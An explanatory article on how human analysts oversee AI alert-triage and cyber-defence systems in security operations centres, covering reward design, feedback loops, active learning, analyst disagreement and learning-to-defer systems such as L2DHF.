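# Human oversight of AI security systems: validating alerts and shaping what the system learns

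## How AI security systems decide, and the two roles people can play

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools of possible attacks. AI systems now do part of this work. Some rank alerts, some investigate them, and a few, mostly in research, choose and carry out the defence. People still oversee nearly all of these systems, but "human oversight" covers very different arrangements. An analyst who rejects a wrong verdict corrects one case, but the system may repeat the mistake unless the rejection is used to change how it decides, and often the rejection is not used at all.

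SOCs have adopted AI faster than they have worked out how to use it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made the tools a defined part of the SOC's work. The most common approach, at 38%, is to run a vendor's product without customising it. A team that does this may have little say over whether the product learns from its analysts.

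### From raw event to response

Computers constantly record events such as logins, file copies, program starts and connections between machines. Hubbard, also writing for SANS, divides a SOC's work on these records into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response.

A company's backup server copies files to many machines every Sunday at 2 a.m. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual computers, records each connection and sends the records to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across the company and applies detection rules to them. One rule flags any machine that opens sessions on many others within a few minutes, because intruders do this when they spread from the first computer they broke into. The backup matches the rule, so the SIEM raises an alert.

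The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and what to do next. If it looks worth pursuing, an investigation follows to find out which account opened the sessions, what it copied and whether the same thing happened last Sunday. If the answers point to an intruder, the response might be to isolate the server, which means cutting it off from the rest of the network. In this case there is no intruder, and isolating the server would only stop the backup.

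The alert is false, but the rule behind it is sensible, because an intruder who took over the backup server could use the same connections at the same hour. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) built this kind of confusion into a test network for automated defenders. In one of its attack scenarios, a routine backup job opens a remote session on a server while the intruder also has one open, and the two overlap in the server's log. An administrator's health check meanwhile produces a port scan that looks just like an attacker's reconnaissance.

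SOCs usually divide human work by seniority. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). SOCs rarely have enough analysts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

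Very few alerts are real, which makes the job harder than the volume alone would suggest. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, even if a classifier caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless alerts, analysts would still get about 100 false alarms for each real alert. Other SOCs will have different rates, but the same arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare.

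### The AI on that path

A classifier sorts alerts using what it learned from past alerts labelled, for example, "attack" or "harmless". It takes the features of a new alert (which machine, what hour, how many connections, which rule fired) and produces a score. The SOC can use the score to order the queue or to drop low-scoring alerts before an analyst sees them. A good classifier would put the Sunday alert near the bottom. The evidence that such tools work well in daily use is weaker than the number of publications suggests. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs, and most of the others relied on public benchmark data or simulations.

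Language-model agents are large language models that investigate alerts using the SOC's tools. An agent reads the alert, queries the logs, chooses the next query based on the results, and writes up a conclusion. Google Cloud has made one generally available that gathers evidence on its own and gives a verdict with an explanation. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google claimed in June 2026 that the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and had cut a typical half-hour analysis to a minute. These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure whether the verdicts are right.

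Automated investigation can also lead directly to a response. In Microsoft's Defender XDR, an investigation labels each piece of evidence "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found" and identifies a remedy, such as isolating a device or quarantining a file. Depending on the customer's settings, the product applies the remedy at once or holds it until someone approves it.

Reinforcement-learning agents go further by learning which defensive actions to take through trial and error. Almost all of this training happens in simulators, because an agent needs a great many attempts to learn and its mistakes could disconnect real servers. But simulators are less realistic. Du and Kiekintveld cite an experiment in which policies from a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on an emulated version of the same network, where real software was running. Their own agent trained directly in an emulated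 network, which was closer to a company's network but still very different from one, with eight machines, scripted attackers and artificial users.

### Policy, reward and policy learning

A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call it a "state-to-action decision rule" in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. Their agents' policies assign probabilities to actions, such as restoring a server or continuing to watch, based on the signs observed on the network.

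The reward is the number that tells a learning system how good an action or outcome was. Mujtaba and colleagues work in CybORG, a simulated network in which an attacking program and a defending program each act at every step. The defender's basic reward at each step is:

reward = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − (compromised servers) − (1 if the defender restored a machine) − (10 if the attacker carried out an "impact" action, which degrades a service)

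The best possible score is zero. Restoring a machine to its original state carries a penalty because it interrupts service for one step.

Suppose the attacker holds three ordinary hosts and one server and makes no further progress. If the defender only watches, it loses 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2 points a step, or 6.0 points over five steps. If it restores the server in the first step, it loses 2.2 points in that step and, because the server stays clean, 0.2 in each of the remaining four, for a total of 3.0. An untrained agent might restore the server one time in ten. After many games in which restoring loses fewer points, the training algorithm raises that probability. This adjustment is policy learning, the process by which data, rewards or feedback change the policy and so change later decisions.

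The agent's preference for restoring servers follows from the penalties people chose, so nobody has to instruct it to restore them. If the designers had set the penalty for restoring at 5 instead of 1, the penalties over the same five steps would total 7.0 points with a restore and 6.0 without, and an agent that looked no further ahead would learn to leave the intruder in place.

The calculation also assumes that the server is compromised, which the defender usually cannot observe directly. If the backup server were healthy, wiping it on a Sunday would lose the defender a point and gain nothing. An agent could learn from such losses to hold back, but only if its training included a Sunday backup. Du and Kiekintveld list the rhythm of legitimate traffic among the things simulators leave out.

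Systems without a reward have policies too. A classifier's policy is its scoring function plus the threshold above which an alert reaches the queue, and it changes when the team retrains the classifier on new labels. In a language-model agent, the learned part of the policy is in the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), but the instructions and documents it receives also affect what it does.

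An operating rule, by contrast, is a written limit set by people, such as "isolate laptops without asking, never servers". Commercial products have settings like this. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a setting with which customers can require approval before the software acts on files in core operating-system folders, while it handles files elsewhere automatically. Customers can also set different automation levels for different groups of devices.

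An operating rule constrains the policy without changing it. If an agent's policy makes it very likely to isolate the backup server, a rule against isolating servers will block the action each time, but the agent will be just as likely to try it after someone deletes the rule. This difference is easy to miss because companies commonly call their written rules "policies" too. *Agentic AI Cybersecurity Framework* (Kebande, 2026) has a "policy evaluation" step that checks actions against the organisation's policies, and a separate "policy updates" step that adjusts how the system decides based on results.

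### Changing one outcome or changing later ones

Suppose an AI agent labels the Sunday alert malicious and proposes to isolate the backup server. An analyst recognises the backup and rejects the proposal, so the copying finishes and the case closes. She has acted as a validator, someone who confirms or rejects individual outputs, and her decision changed the outcome of this one case. If her rejection also changes how the system handles the same alert a week later, she is a participant in learning.

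*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes language-model agents that work as apprentices to SOC analysts. A human apprentice would learn from being corrected, but the agent needs a specific learning process to capture the correction and keep it for later use. According to the paper, engineers can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, train the model further on examples of good answers, train it with rewards derived from human ratings, or store what analysts know in documents that the agent looks up. The paper mainly sets out a vision, with a preliminary case study at one SOC, so it supports the need for such a process better than it shows that any of these methods works.

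*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an intrusion detection system that Kim and colleagues designed. Analysts investigate the alerts that the system ranks highest, as validators do, but the outcome of each investigation also updates how the system prioritises alerts.

We can distinguish the two roles in any system by asking what the system will do differently on the next similar case after the person's input, for how long, and through which component. For the Sunday alert, the answers vary considerably with the input.

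| What the person does | The following Sunday | For how long | Component that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the verdict, and the tool only files the rejection | Same alert, same verdict | No lasting change | None |
| Writes a rule to ignore this alert from the backup server on Sundays from 2 to 4 a.m. | No alert reaches an analyst | Until someone removes the rule | Operating rule |
| Adds a note about the backup to the agent's reference documents | The agent may call the alert harmless, if its search turns up the note | As long as the note stays there | Stored documents |
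| Labels the alert harmless, and the team retrains the classifier on its labels | Probably a lower score, for this alert and for others like it | Until later training outweighs it | The classifier's policy |
| Raises the penalty for needless isolation and retrains the reinforcement-learning agent | Isolation becomes less likely, on this server and perhaps on others | Until someone retrains it with other rewards | The agent's policy |

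Writing the rule changes what happens every later Sunday even though no system has learned anything, so the test has to be about the component. The rule is precise and easy to reverse, but it also gives an intruder two unwatched hours a week on the backup server. A label can also affect alerts that resemble this one in ways nobody chose, though one label among many thousands may have no visible effect. The safest way to apply the test is therefore to run the same alert through the system again and compare the results, instead of trusting the claim that a product "learns from feedback".

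Participating in learning isn't automatically better than validating. When a tired analyst dismisses a real attack, her mistake affects that case. If her dismissal also becomes a training label, the system may learn to dismiss similar attacks that she never sees.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight more often describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines these terms by what the person can do and when. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval of each action. With a person on the loop, it acts by itself within limits agreed beforehand, while the person watches and can veto an action or halt the system. With a person out of the loop, it acts by itself and the person finds out afterwards or not at all.

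One system can mix these arrangements. It can have an approval gate for servers, meaning it must wait for a person's approval before acting, but no gate for laptops. It can also defer, passing low-confidence cases to an analyst and deciding the rest alone.

Writers use "human-in-the-loop" loosely. Mohsin and colleagues apply it to a level of autonomy at which the AI acts and analysts step in only for exceptions, which Ghanem's definitions would class as "on the loop". In *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, Google Cloud promises to keep the human in the loop for final decisions and oversight, which is a claim about who has authority. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which were not specifically about SOCs, practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop.

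These terms specify when a person can act and with what authority, but not whether the system learns from the person's decision. Microsoft's approval settings are an example. Under the strictest form of semi-automation, the software may not act on any file until someone approves, and a request that nobody answers within seven days counts as rejected. Microsoft says that approving an action lets it go ahead, but doesn't mention any change to later verdicts. It may use such decisions to improve its products in some other way, but the approval itself doesn't guarantee that. An analyst could correctly reject the isolation of the backup server every Sunday for a year and still get the same request the following Sunday.

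A person can also shape what the system learns without controlling its individual decisions. For example, a system might close low-risk alerts overnight without human approval. On Monday, an analyst corrects the labels on a sample of the closed cases, and at the end of the month the team retrains the classifier on her corrections. She was out of the loop and could not have stopped any of the original decisions, but she has more influence over how the system handles next month's alerts than a colleague who approves each action by hand.

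## What happens to an analyst's verdict on an alert

An analyst opens the Sunday backup alert, recognises the backup and marks the alert "false positive". Her verdict closes the ticket. It may also be added to a store of past verdicts, added to the training data for a classifier, or used to change the detection rule that raised the alert. Each use affects later Sunday alerts differently and after a different delay.

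### From the click to the next alert

If the software only closes the ticket, the analyst's verdict settles that alert and has no later effect. Whoever is on duty the following Sunday has to investigate a similar alert from scratch unless they think to search the old tickets.

Wrongly closing a ticket can do harm because people seldom look at closed tickets again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a language model that gives the final verdict on alerts. If the model decides an alert is a true positive, the alert goes to an analyst, who can catch a mistake within minutes. Alerts it judges to be false positives are closed, possibly without any human review, so a mistake may never be corrected. The instructions therefore set a stricter standard for closing an alert. The model needs either a harmless explanation of the activity or an alert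 whose own contents show no sign of an attacker, and it can't close an alert just because a search found no other suspicious events.

A store of past verdicts has a more lasting effect. Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, describe one built at Airbus. Their system links unusual events into a graph and compares it with graphs that analysts have already marked as false positives. If the new graph is similar enough to one of these, the system drops it and nobody sees an alert. With a store like this, the verdict could take effect by the next Sunday. If the system requires an exact match, a backup that starts five minutes late will raise the alert again, but a loose match will also hide an intruder who opens similar connections from the same server. L2DHF, a research system that learns which alerts to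 hand to a person, also stores validated alerts, but uses them to update its reward.

The Airbus system has a separate store for behaviour that is dangerous but permitted, such as an administrator's work. The Sunday backup arguably belongs there, since the rule correctly found one machine opening sessions on many others. Such cases are common. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working SOC with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, where 49% of alerts were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. Another 27% were attack attempts that failed. With only a "false positive" button, an analyst can't record whether the detector made a mistake or correctly detected something the company allows.

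When the verdict becomes a training label, it has no effect until the next retraining. Suppose the analyst gives a verdict on Sunday 4 October and the team retrains its classifier at the end of each month. The alert comes back with its old score on 11, 18 and 25 October, and could first score lower on Sunday 1 November. Some teams retrain when the data shift instead of on fixed dates. Ndichu and colleagues describe drift detectors, which monitor the statistics of a model's predictions and trigger retraining when these change.

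Analysts usually give verdicts to get through their queue, which can make the verdicts poor training labels. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) describes a SOC whose software put signals from its intrusion detection system into random batches. If a batch contained several copies of a true positive, the software marked one copy as true and the rest as false positives, because nobody needed a second alert about the same thing. A classifier trained on those records would get contradictory labels for the same attack.

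The verdict can also lead someone to change the detection rule, for example by adding an exception for the backup server. The change takes effect as soon as the new rule goes live. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes narrowing a rule as permanent, unlike triage, which deals with the alerts the rule produces. Activity covered by the exception no longer produces an alert to store, label or count, so the SOC has no record of how often the exception applies.

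Raising a threshold is even less selective. If the backup alert scores 0.33 and the team raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 to remove it, every other alert in that range, from any machine, disappears too.

### How much of this loop exists

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed whether confirmed false positives and stable harmless patterns feed back into filters, rules and detector thresholds, and concluded that in the literature this happens only partially. A few studies on real SOC data record analysts' decisions over time and use them to improve later filtering. Some commercial products also pass results back to earlier stages, but their vendors keep the tuning logic private, so outsiders can't tell what effect a given verdict has.

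According to the survey, the field lacks a formal, auditable interface between analysts' verdicts and detector tuning. Such an interface would have to avoid suppression drift, in which a system gradually ignores a wider range of activity, and keep attackers from controlling what the system ignores.

The survey also sorted its 87 core studies by how people and software work together. In 55, the software screens alerts without feedback while it runs, in 25 it supports an analyst who decides, and in only 7 the two adapt to each other. The last count may be too high. Two of the 7 are a field study of how 45 analysts used GPT-4 and a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant, and judging by the survey's descriptions, neither tested a system that learned from verdicts on alerts.

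Such learning could shorten the queue most directly in filtering, yet only one of the 11 filtering studies is among the seven. That study, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events and has analysts label whole groups instead of single alerts. In the study's own evaluation, this cut analysts' workload by about 90%. The saving comes from applying one verdict to many alerts, which also spreads any mistake across the whole group.

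### Choosing which alerts to ask about

Analysts can label only a small share of alerts, so it matters which ones they label. In active learning, the system selects the cases whose labels would improve it most and shows them to an analyst. Suppose a classifier gives three alerts scores of 0.02, 0.51 and 0.97, where 1 means a certain attack. A verdict on the middle alert will probably change the classifier most, because its score is the least certain. If hundreds of other alerts resemble that one, the verdict is even more useful.

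This can conflict with the SOC's ordinary work. The alert scored 0.97 is the most likely to be an attack, so analysts should review it first, but confirming it may improve the classifier very little.

Early systems tended to prioritise the events most likely to be attacks. *AI2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system from MIT and the company PatternEx. Each day, three methods for finding outliers ranked events without using any labels. Analysts then labelled the top events, and a supervised model learned from those labels, improving with each round. The system's detection rate averaged 3.41 times that of an outlier method working without analysts.

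That figure is dated, because the comparison was with a method that received no human input, and security tools have changed a great deal since. The daily cycle is still a useful design, and the concern behind it is still relevant. MIT News reported that companies had abandoned platforms that needed too much of their experts' attention. But because AI2 showed analysts only its top-ranked events, their labels contained little information about attacks that looked ordinary.

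### Kim, Dán and Zhu's framework, step by step

*Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) applies active learning to an attack in progress. The system is designed to determine as fast as possible whether an intruder is in the network now, rather than to learn which kinds of alert are false in general.

It starts with a hidden Markov model of the attack, in which the network is in one of four states: safe, intrusion attempt, buffer overflow (a way of breaking into a machine) or denial of service (flooding a service until it fails). The defender can't see the state, only nine types of alert, any of which may also go off when there is no attack. Every 20 minutes, the network may move from one state to another with known probabilities.

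**Ranking.** At every step, the system considers each alert raised so far and calculates how much an analyst's verdict on it would be expected to help separate "attack" from "no attack". The paper tests two versions of this calculation. Max Ratio picks the alerts whose verdicts should most change the ratio between the probabilities of the observed alerts under the two explanations. Max KL picks those that should make the two explanations predict the most different alerts. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

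**Investigation.** An analyst examines the top alert and reports "true" or "false". The report is wrong with a fixed probability ω. The system has an estimate of ω but isn't told which reports are wrong. It can send the same alert for investigation again.

**Update.** The verdict changes how strongly that alert counts as evidence. Let f be the probability that an alert goes off for innocent reasons in a given step and d the probability that the attacker sets it off. The probability of seeing the alert is then

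P(alert) = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − d)

For the third alert type in the experiment, f is 0.53, and d is 0.962 during an intrusion attempt and zero when the network is safe. The alert therefore has a probability of 0.98 during an attempt and 0.53 otherwise, so it is 1.85 times as likely during an attempt.

A "false" verdict multiplies f by a confidence factor and divides d by it, and a "true" verdict does the reverse. Both probabilities are capped at 1. The factor is smaller for less reliable analysts. In the simplest version it is 2 − 2ω, where ω is the analyst's error rate. An analyst who is wrong one time in ten has a factor of 1.8, and one who guesses has a factor of 1, which changes nothing. If the analyst with the 1.8 factor marks the alert "false", the 1.85 falls to 1.03 and the alert hardly counts; a "true" verdict raises it to 3.40.

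The system combines the evidence from all alerts and declares an attack when the ratio passes a threshold. Otherwise, it ranks the alerts again using what it has just learned.

The update applies only to the alert the analyst examined. Another alert of the same type next week starts again at 0.53 and 0.962. So the verdict affects the current investigation, including which alerts come up next, but does not permanently change how the system treats that type of alert.

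Tests of the framework used 100 simulated runs of 20,000 steps each, with the threshold set so that false detections would come about 250 days apart on average. They compared the framework's methods with a fixed priority list that always investigates the alert types with the lowest false-alarm rates. Max KL cut the average time to detection by 79% with an analyst who never made mistakes, and by 16% with one who was wrong 40% of the time.

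A stealthier attacker, who set off the most informative alert only a tenth as often, was much harder to find. Within 20 steps (6 hours and 40 minutes), Max KL found 70% of these attacks when the analyst made no errors, 42% when the analyst was wrong 20% of the time, and none when the analyst was wrong 40% of the time.

When the system chose alerts at random in the stealthy scenario and the analyst was wrong 40% of the time, detection took longer than with no investigation. Most of the alerts were false, and the analyst repeatedly confirmed false ones as true. The system therefore needed a higher threshold to avoid declaring attacks that weren't there, and this delayed the detection of real ones. Kim and colleagues removed the extra delay by having the system investigate an alert two more times whenever the verdict was "true".

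The analyst was simulated and makes mistakes at the same fixed rate on every alert, so investigating an alert again gives a new chance to get it right. A real analyst who doesn't recognise an attack technique will probably miss it the second time too. *Boosting Cyber Resilience with Human-in-the-loop AI* (Dán, 2024), the slides for a talk on this work, lists how to model human behaviour among the open questions.

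### Attacks that no verdict covers

Kim and colleagues modelled only the three steps of a five-step attack that raise alerts. Leaving out the two silent steps is reasonable for a system that reasons from alerts, but every system that learns from verdicts has the same gap. Analysts judge what the tools flag, so their verdicts provide no information about attacks that raised no alert.

Suppose a company has 40 intrusions in one year. The figures are invented, and a real SOC could never fill in the whole table.

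| What happened | Intrusions | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts saw an alert and escalated it | 22 | "Attack" |
| Analysts saw an alert and dismissed it | 3 | "Harmless" |
| A filter closed the alert automatically | 5 | No human label |
| No tool raised an alert | 10 | Nothing |

The team knows of only 22 of the 40 intrusions, or 55%. A classifier that agreed with every verdict would find all 22 and score 100% on the SOC's own records. Analysts never judged 15 of the other 18 and misjudged the remaining 3. Ten more years at the same rate would add 220 correct attack labels, but none for silent attacks.

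Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies it in child-welfare hotlines, where the authorities learn how a case turned out only if a call screener passed it on. In the paper's simulations, every method that learned from outcomes did worse when the training data had this restriction. A model that only predicted the screeners' decisions was unaffected, because every decision was recorded. But such a model learns what screeners do, which may differ from what is best for the child.

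A SOC can recover some of the missing labels by having analysts review a random sample of the alerts that its filter closed. Because attacks are rare, analysts have to review many alerts to find one. If one closed alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, a sample of 1,000 will contain 0.1 such alerts on average, and a good filter would make the share even lower. Sampling also can't reveal the ten intrusions that raised no alert. Evidence about those has to come from other sources, such as threat hunters, investigations after a breach, or staged attacks that the company commissions against itself.

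### When analysts disagree

A classifier trained on analysts' verdicts partly models the analysts themselves, so it matters whether different analysts would give the same verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested this with four working analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. They prepared four queues from 90 days of real alerts and removed their AI models' scores and the original verdicts. Three queues held alerts that the models had picked out, and the fourth held 2,000 alerts chosen at random from outside the models' top choices. Each analyst worked through two queues and marked each alert "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info", without knowing where the alerts came from. Together, the analysts made 13,798 valid decisions.

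Three of the analysts reviewed the same random queue. Earlier analysts had judged 49.6% of its alerts to be threats.

| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that earlier analysts had called threats | Earlier "threats" that this analyst escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa on this queue was −0.021. On the two model-selected queues that two analysts reviewed, it was 0.588 and 0.422. The authors take this as a sign that well-ranked queues help analysts agree, though those alerts may simply have been easier to judge.

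The study's main purpose was to test whether analysts' escalations were more accurate on alerts that two of the models had both selected. Escalations were correct 72.7% of the time on those alerts, against 62.1% on the random queue, but only one analyst reviewed the selected alerts and escalated just 22 of them. The authors estimated the statistical power at about 0.18, meaning the test had about an 18% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they were looking for, so the comparison is inconclusive. The disagreement on the random queue is much better established because it is based on 6,000 decisions, although these came from three people at one company.

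These decisions may also not reflect normal work. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, which leaves 1.35 seconds per alert for a queue of 2,000, so the analysts must have marked many alerts in bulk. Since the "correct" answers were earlier analysts' verdicts, the table can't show who was right about the attacks.

If a system trains on verdicts, such disagreement means that what it learns depends on which analysts gave them. A classifier trained on A1's verdicts would learn that most of these alerts deserve attention, while one trained on A2's would learn that few do. Pooling the verdicts wouldn't produce a neutral standard either, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset but A2's choices don't look random. Someone who escalated alerts blindly would have matched the earlier "threat" verdicts about half the time, and A2 matched them 14% of the time. A2 seems to have had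 a different idea of what to escalate.

*REFINE* (2026), a framework for updating an AI agent that triages alerts, uses analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss as its labels. Each update learns from the labels of a particular period, within limits. The framework accepts disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards, since they may know different things about a machine or tolerate different risks. That seems right for questions of priority, but whether an intruder was on the server has one correct answer, and the system can't separate the two kinds of disagreement if its training set mixes them. A SOC could at least record who gave each verdict and have several analysts judge a shared sample of alerts, so that it knows how much they disagree before it trains the system.

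Analysts' verdicts can also reflect their tools' classifications. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that one field, the category the SIEM had assigned to each alert, predicted the original verdicts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If engineers had used past verdicts to revise those categories, analysts and software would have been reinforcing each other's earlier classifications. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. The 0.995 score also needs checking, because their logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the same field among its inputs and scored only 0.798.

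### How dismissals build blind spots

Each dismissal may be reasonable when the analyst makes it. But if many dismissals lead the system to stop showing a type of alert, it also stops receiving the verdicts that could correct it.

Suppose analysts see 1,000 alerts of one type in a month and 10 of them are real attacks. The team retrains its filter on the verdicts and hides the lower-scoring half of the alerts. If the next month brings the same number of alerts and attacks, and the hidden half contains 2 of the attacks, analysts see 500 alerts with 8 attacks. The filter then halves the queue again and hides 2 more attacks, leaving 250 alerts with 6. Detected attacks have fallen by 40%, but the SOC can't see this because nobody gives verdicts on hidden alerts. Its dashboard appears to show progress, because the share of alerts that turn out to be real has risen from 1% to 2.4% and the workload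 has fallen by three quarters.

Exceptions in detection rules similarly accumulate and persist in rule repositories, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes. An analyst has a clear reason to add an exception when the same false alarm keeps coming back, but nobody has much reason to remove one, since an outdated exception doesn't trigger any alerts. For example, the company might replace the backup server and give its old address to another machine, which would then go unwatched for two hours every Sunday.

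Ndichu and colleagues also warn that labels from tired analysts may contain the biases that the learning methods are supposed to correct. An attacker may also corrupt the learning by influencing the feedback or the activity that the system learns to treat as normal.

### Checks before an update goes live

A second reviewer can check verdicts before they affect future alerts. Reviewing every dismissal would defeat the purpose of automation, but a SOC could reserve the second review for verdicts that will create an exception or hide a whole group of alerts. Kim and colleagues simulated repeat investigations only for "true" verdicts, but wrong dismissals are the more dangerous errors for a system that learns to suppress alerts. The second reviewer should judge the alert without seeing the first verdict, because otherwise their agreement would be weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

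Before releasing an update, the team can replay attacks it kept out of the training data. If the old version caught an attack and the new one misses it, the team holds the update. For the backup exception, the test attacks should include one by an intruder who uses the backup server at 2:30 on a Sunday morning. This test covers only the attacks somebody thought to include but, unlike everyday verdicts, it measures missed attacks.

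Ghifiardi and Rachman propose a different test for moving their models to a new organisation. When the models are run on 30 days of unseen data, fewer than 10% of the alerts they select should be harmless. This would rule out a model that wastes analysts' time, but a model that failed to select half of the attacks could still pass. They also propose a 30-day trial in shadow mode, in which the system makes its choices alongside the analysts without affecting the work, and the team compares the two on accuracy, missed threats and time per alert.

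Expiry dates deal with exceptions that remain in place after the reason for them is gone. If each exception lapses after 90 days, the alert comes back once and an analyst decides whether the reason still holds. A SOC with 200 exceptions would review about two a day, which is little work, but the review only helps if analysts look at the alert instead of renewing the exception by habit.

Finally, the team needs a way to undo a bad update. Undoing a change to a rule can be as simple as restoring the previous text. For a trained model, the team has to keep the earlier version and a record of which verdicts went into the new one, so that it can leave out the bad labels when it retrains. Dey and colleagues keep a random sample of past normal events, partly so that they can rebuild their models. Restoring an old model doesn't reopen the alerts that the faulty one closed, so the team also has to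 run those alerts through the restored version and have analysts review any that it flags.

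## Learning which alerts to hand to a person

Active learning picks alerts whose labels would be useful for training. In learning to defer, the system instead hands over the alerts it would probably get wrong by itself, and the analyst makes the final decision on them.

### A predictor and a second model

Learning to defer uses two models. A predictor classifies each case, and a second model, often called a rejector, decides whether to use the prediction or pass the case to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training both models from samples of an expert's decisions. In the simplest version, a mistake counts the same whether the person or the predictor makes it, so the best rejector defers whenever the person is more likely to be right.

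Suppose a predictor correctly classifies 70% of the alerts for a certain type of unusual login. Deferring these alerts to an analyst improves accuracy if the analyst is right 90% of the time, but reduces it if the analyst is right only 60% of the time. The decision to defer therefore depends on the analyst's accuracy as well as the predictor's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, using both human and synthetic experts, but did not test it on security alerts.

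A simpler method defers to a person whenever the predictor's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. For example, four classifiers might vote on each alert's priority, with the system accepting the result if at least three agree. If they split two against two on the Sunday backup alert, the system sends it to the analyst. Her answer doesn't change the classifiers or the threshold, so the classifiers split again every Sunday until someone retrains them or the system stores her answer.

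A fixed threshold also misses mistakes made with high confidence. Four classifiers trained on the same data can all make the same error, and then nobody reviews the alert.

### How L2DHF works

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, replaced the fixed threshold with a reinforcement-learning agent in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025). They call their system L2DHF, for "learning to defer with human feedback".

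The predictor is a group of four classifiers that together assign each alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal. "Normal" means the alert isn't a threat. The system then looks for a match in a store of alerts that analysts have already validated. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's priority, even if the predictor assigned a different one, and the agent never handles the alert.

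For every other alert, the system builds the state, which is the list of numbers the agent observes before it acts. The first number is the predictor's priority, from 4 for critical to 0 for normal. Each feature of the alert then has its own number. If the feature's value matches only the group of past alerts that analysts called "high", for example, the number is 3. If it matches no group or more than one, the number is 10, for "unknown". Another number gives the group closest to the new alert overall. The last number is 10 until an analyst reviews the alert, and then becomes the analyst's priority.

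The agent can either accept the predictor's priority or defer the alert to the analyst. If it defers, the analyst's priority becomes final and goes into the store, and the system compares it with the predictor's to calculate a reward. A neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and training moves these estimates towards the rewards from past decisions. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate.

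The analyst's answer therefore immediately settles any later alert that matches it in the store, and gradually changes, through the neural network, how the agent handles alerts that are only similar. The agent might learn, for example, that the predictor's "medium" is often wrong when most features match alerts that analysts called normal. The predictor doesn't learn from the answer unless the SOC also retrains it, which Jalalvand and colleagues suggest but did not do in their experiment.

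### The reward sets how cautious the agent is

L2DHF calculates the reward with a fixed formula that the designer writes and that uses the analyst's priority as one of its inputs. Ndichu and colleagues describe it as a reward model learned from analysts' preferences, but the L2DHF paper has no such model.

- Accepting the predictor's priority earns 0.
- Deferring an alert that the predictor got right costs q.
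- Deferring an alert that the predictor got wrong earns z plus a bonus b, which depends on the priority the analyst assigns.

In the experiment, q was 5 and z was 1. The bonus was 0 for normal alerts, 2 for low, 4 for medium, 6 for high and 8 for critical.

These numbers determine how likely a mistake has to be before asking is worthwhile. If the predictor is wrong with probability p, deferring earns on average

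p × (z + b) − (1 − p) × q

Accepting earns nothing, so the agent breaks even when this expression is zero, which happens at

p = q / (q + z + b)

| Analyst's priority | Reward for deferring a mistake | Break-even probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% |
| High | 7 | 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 83% |

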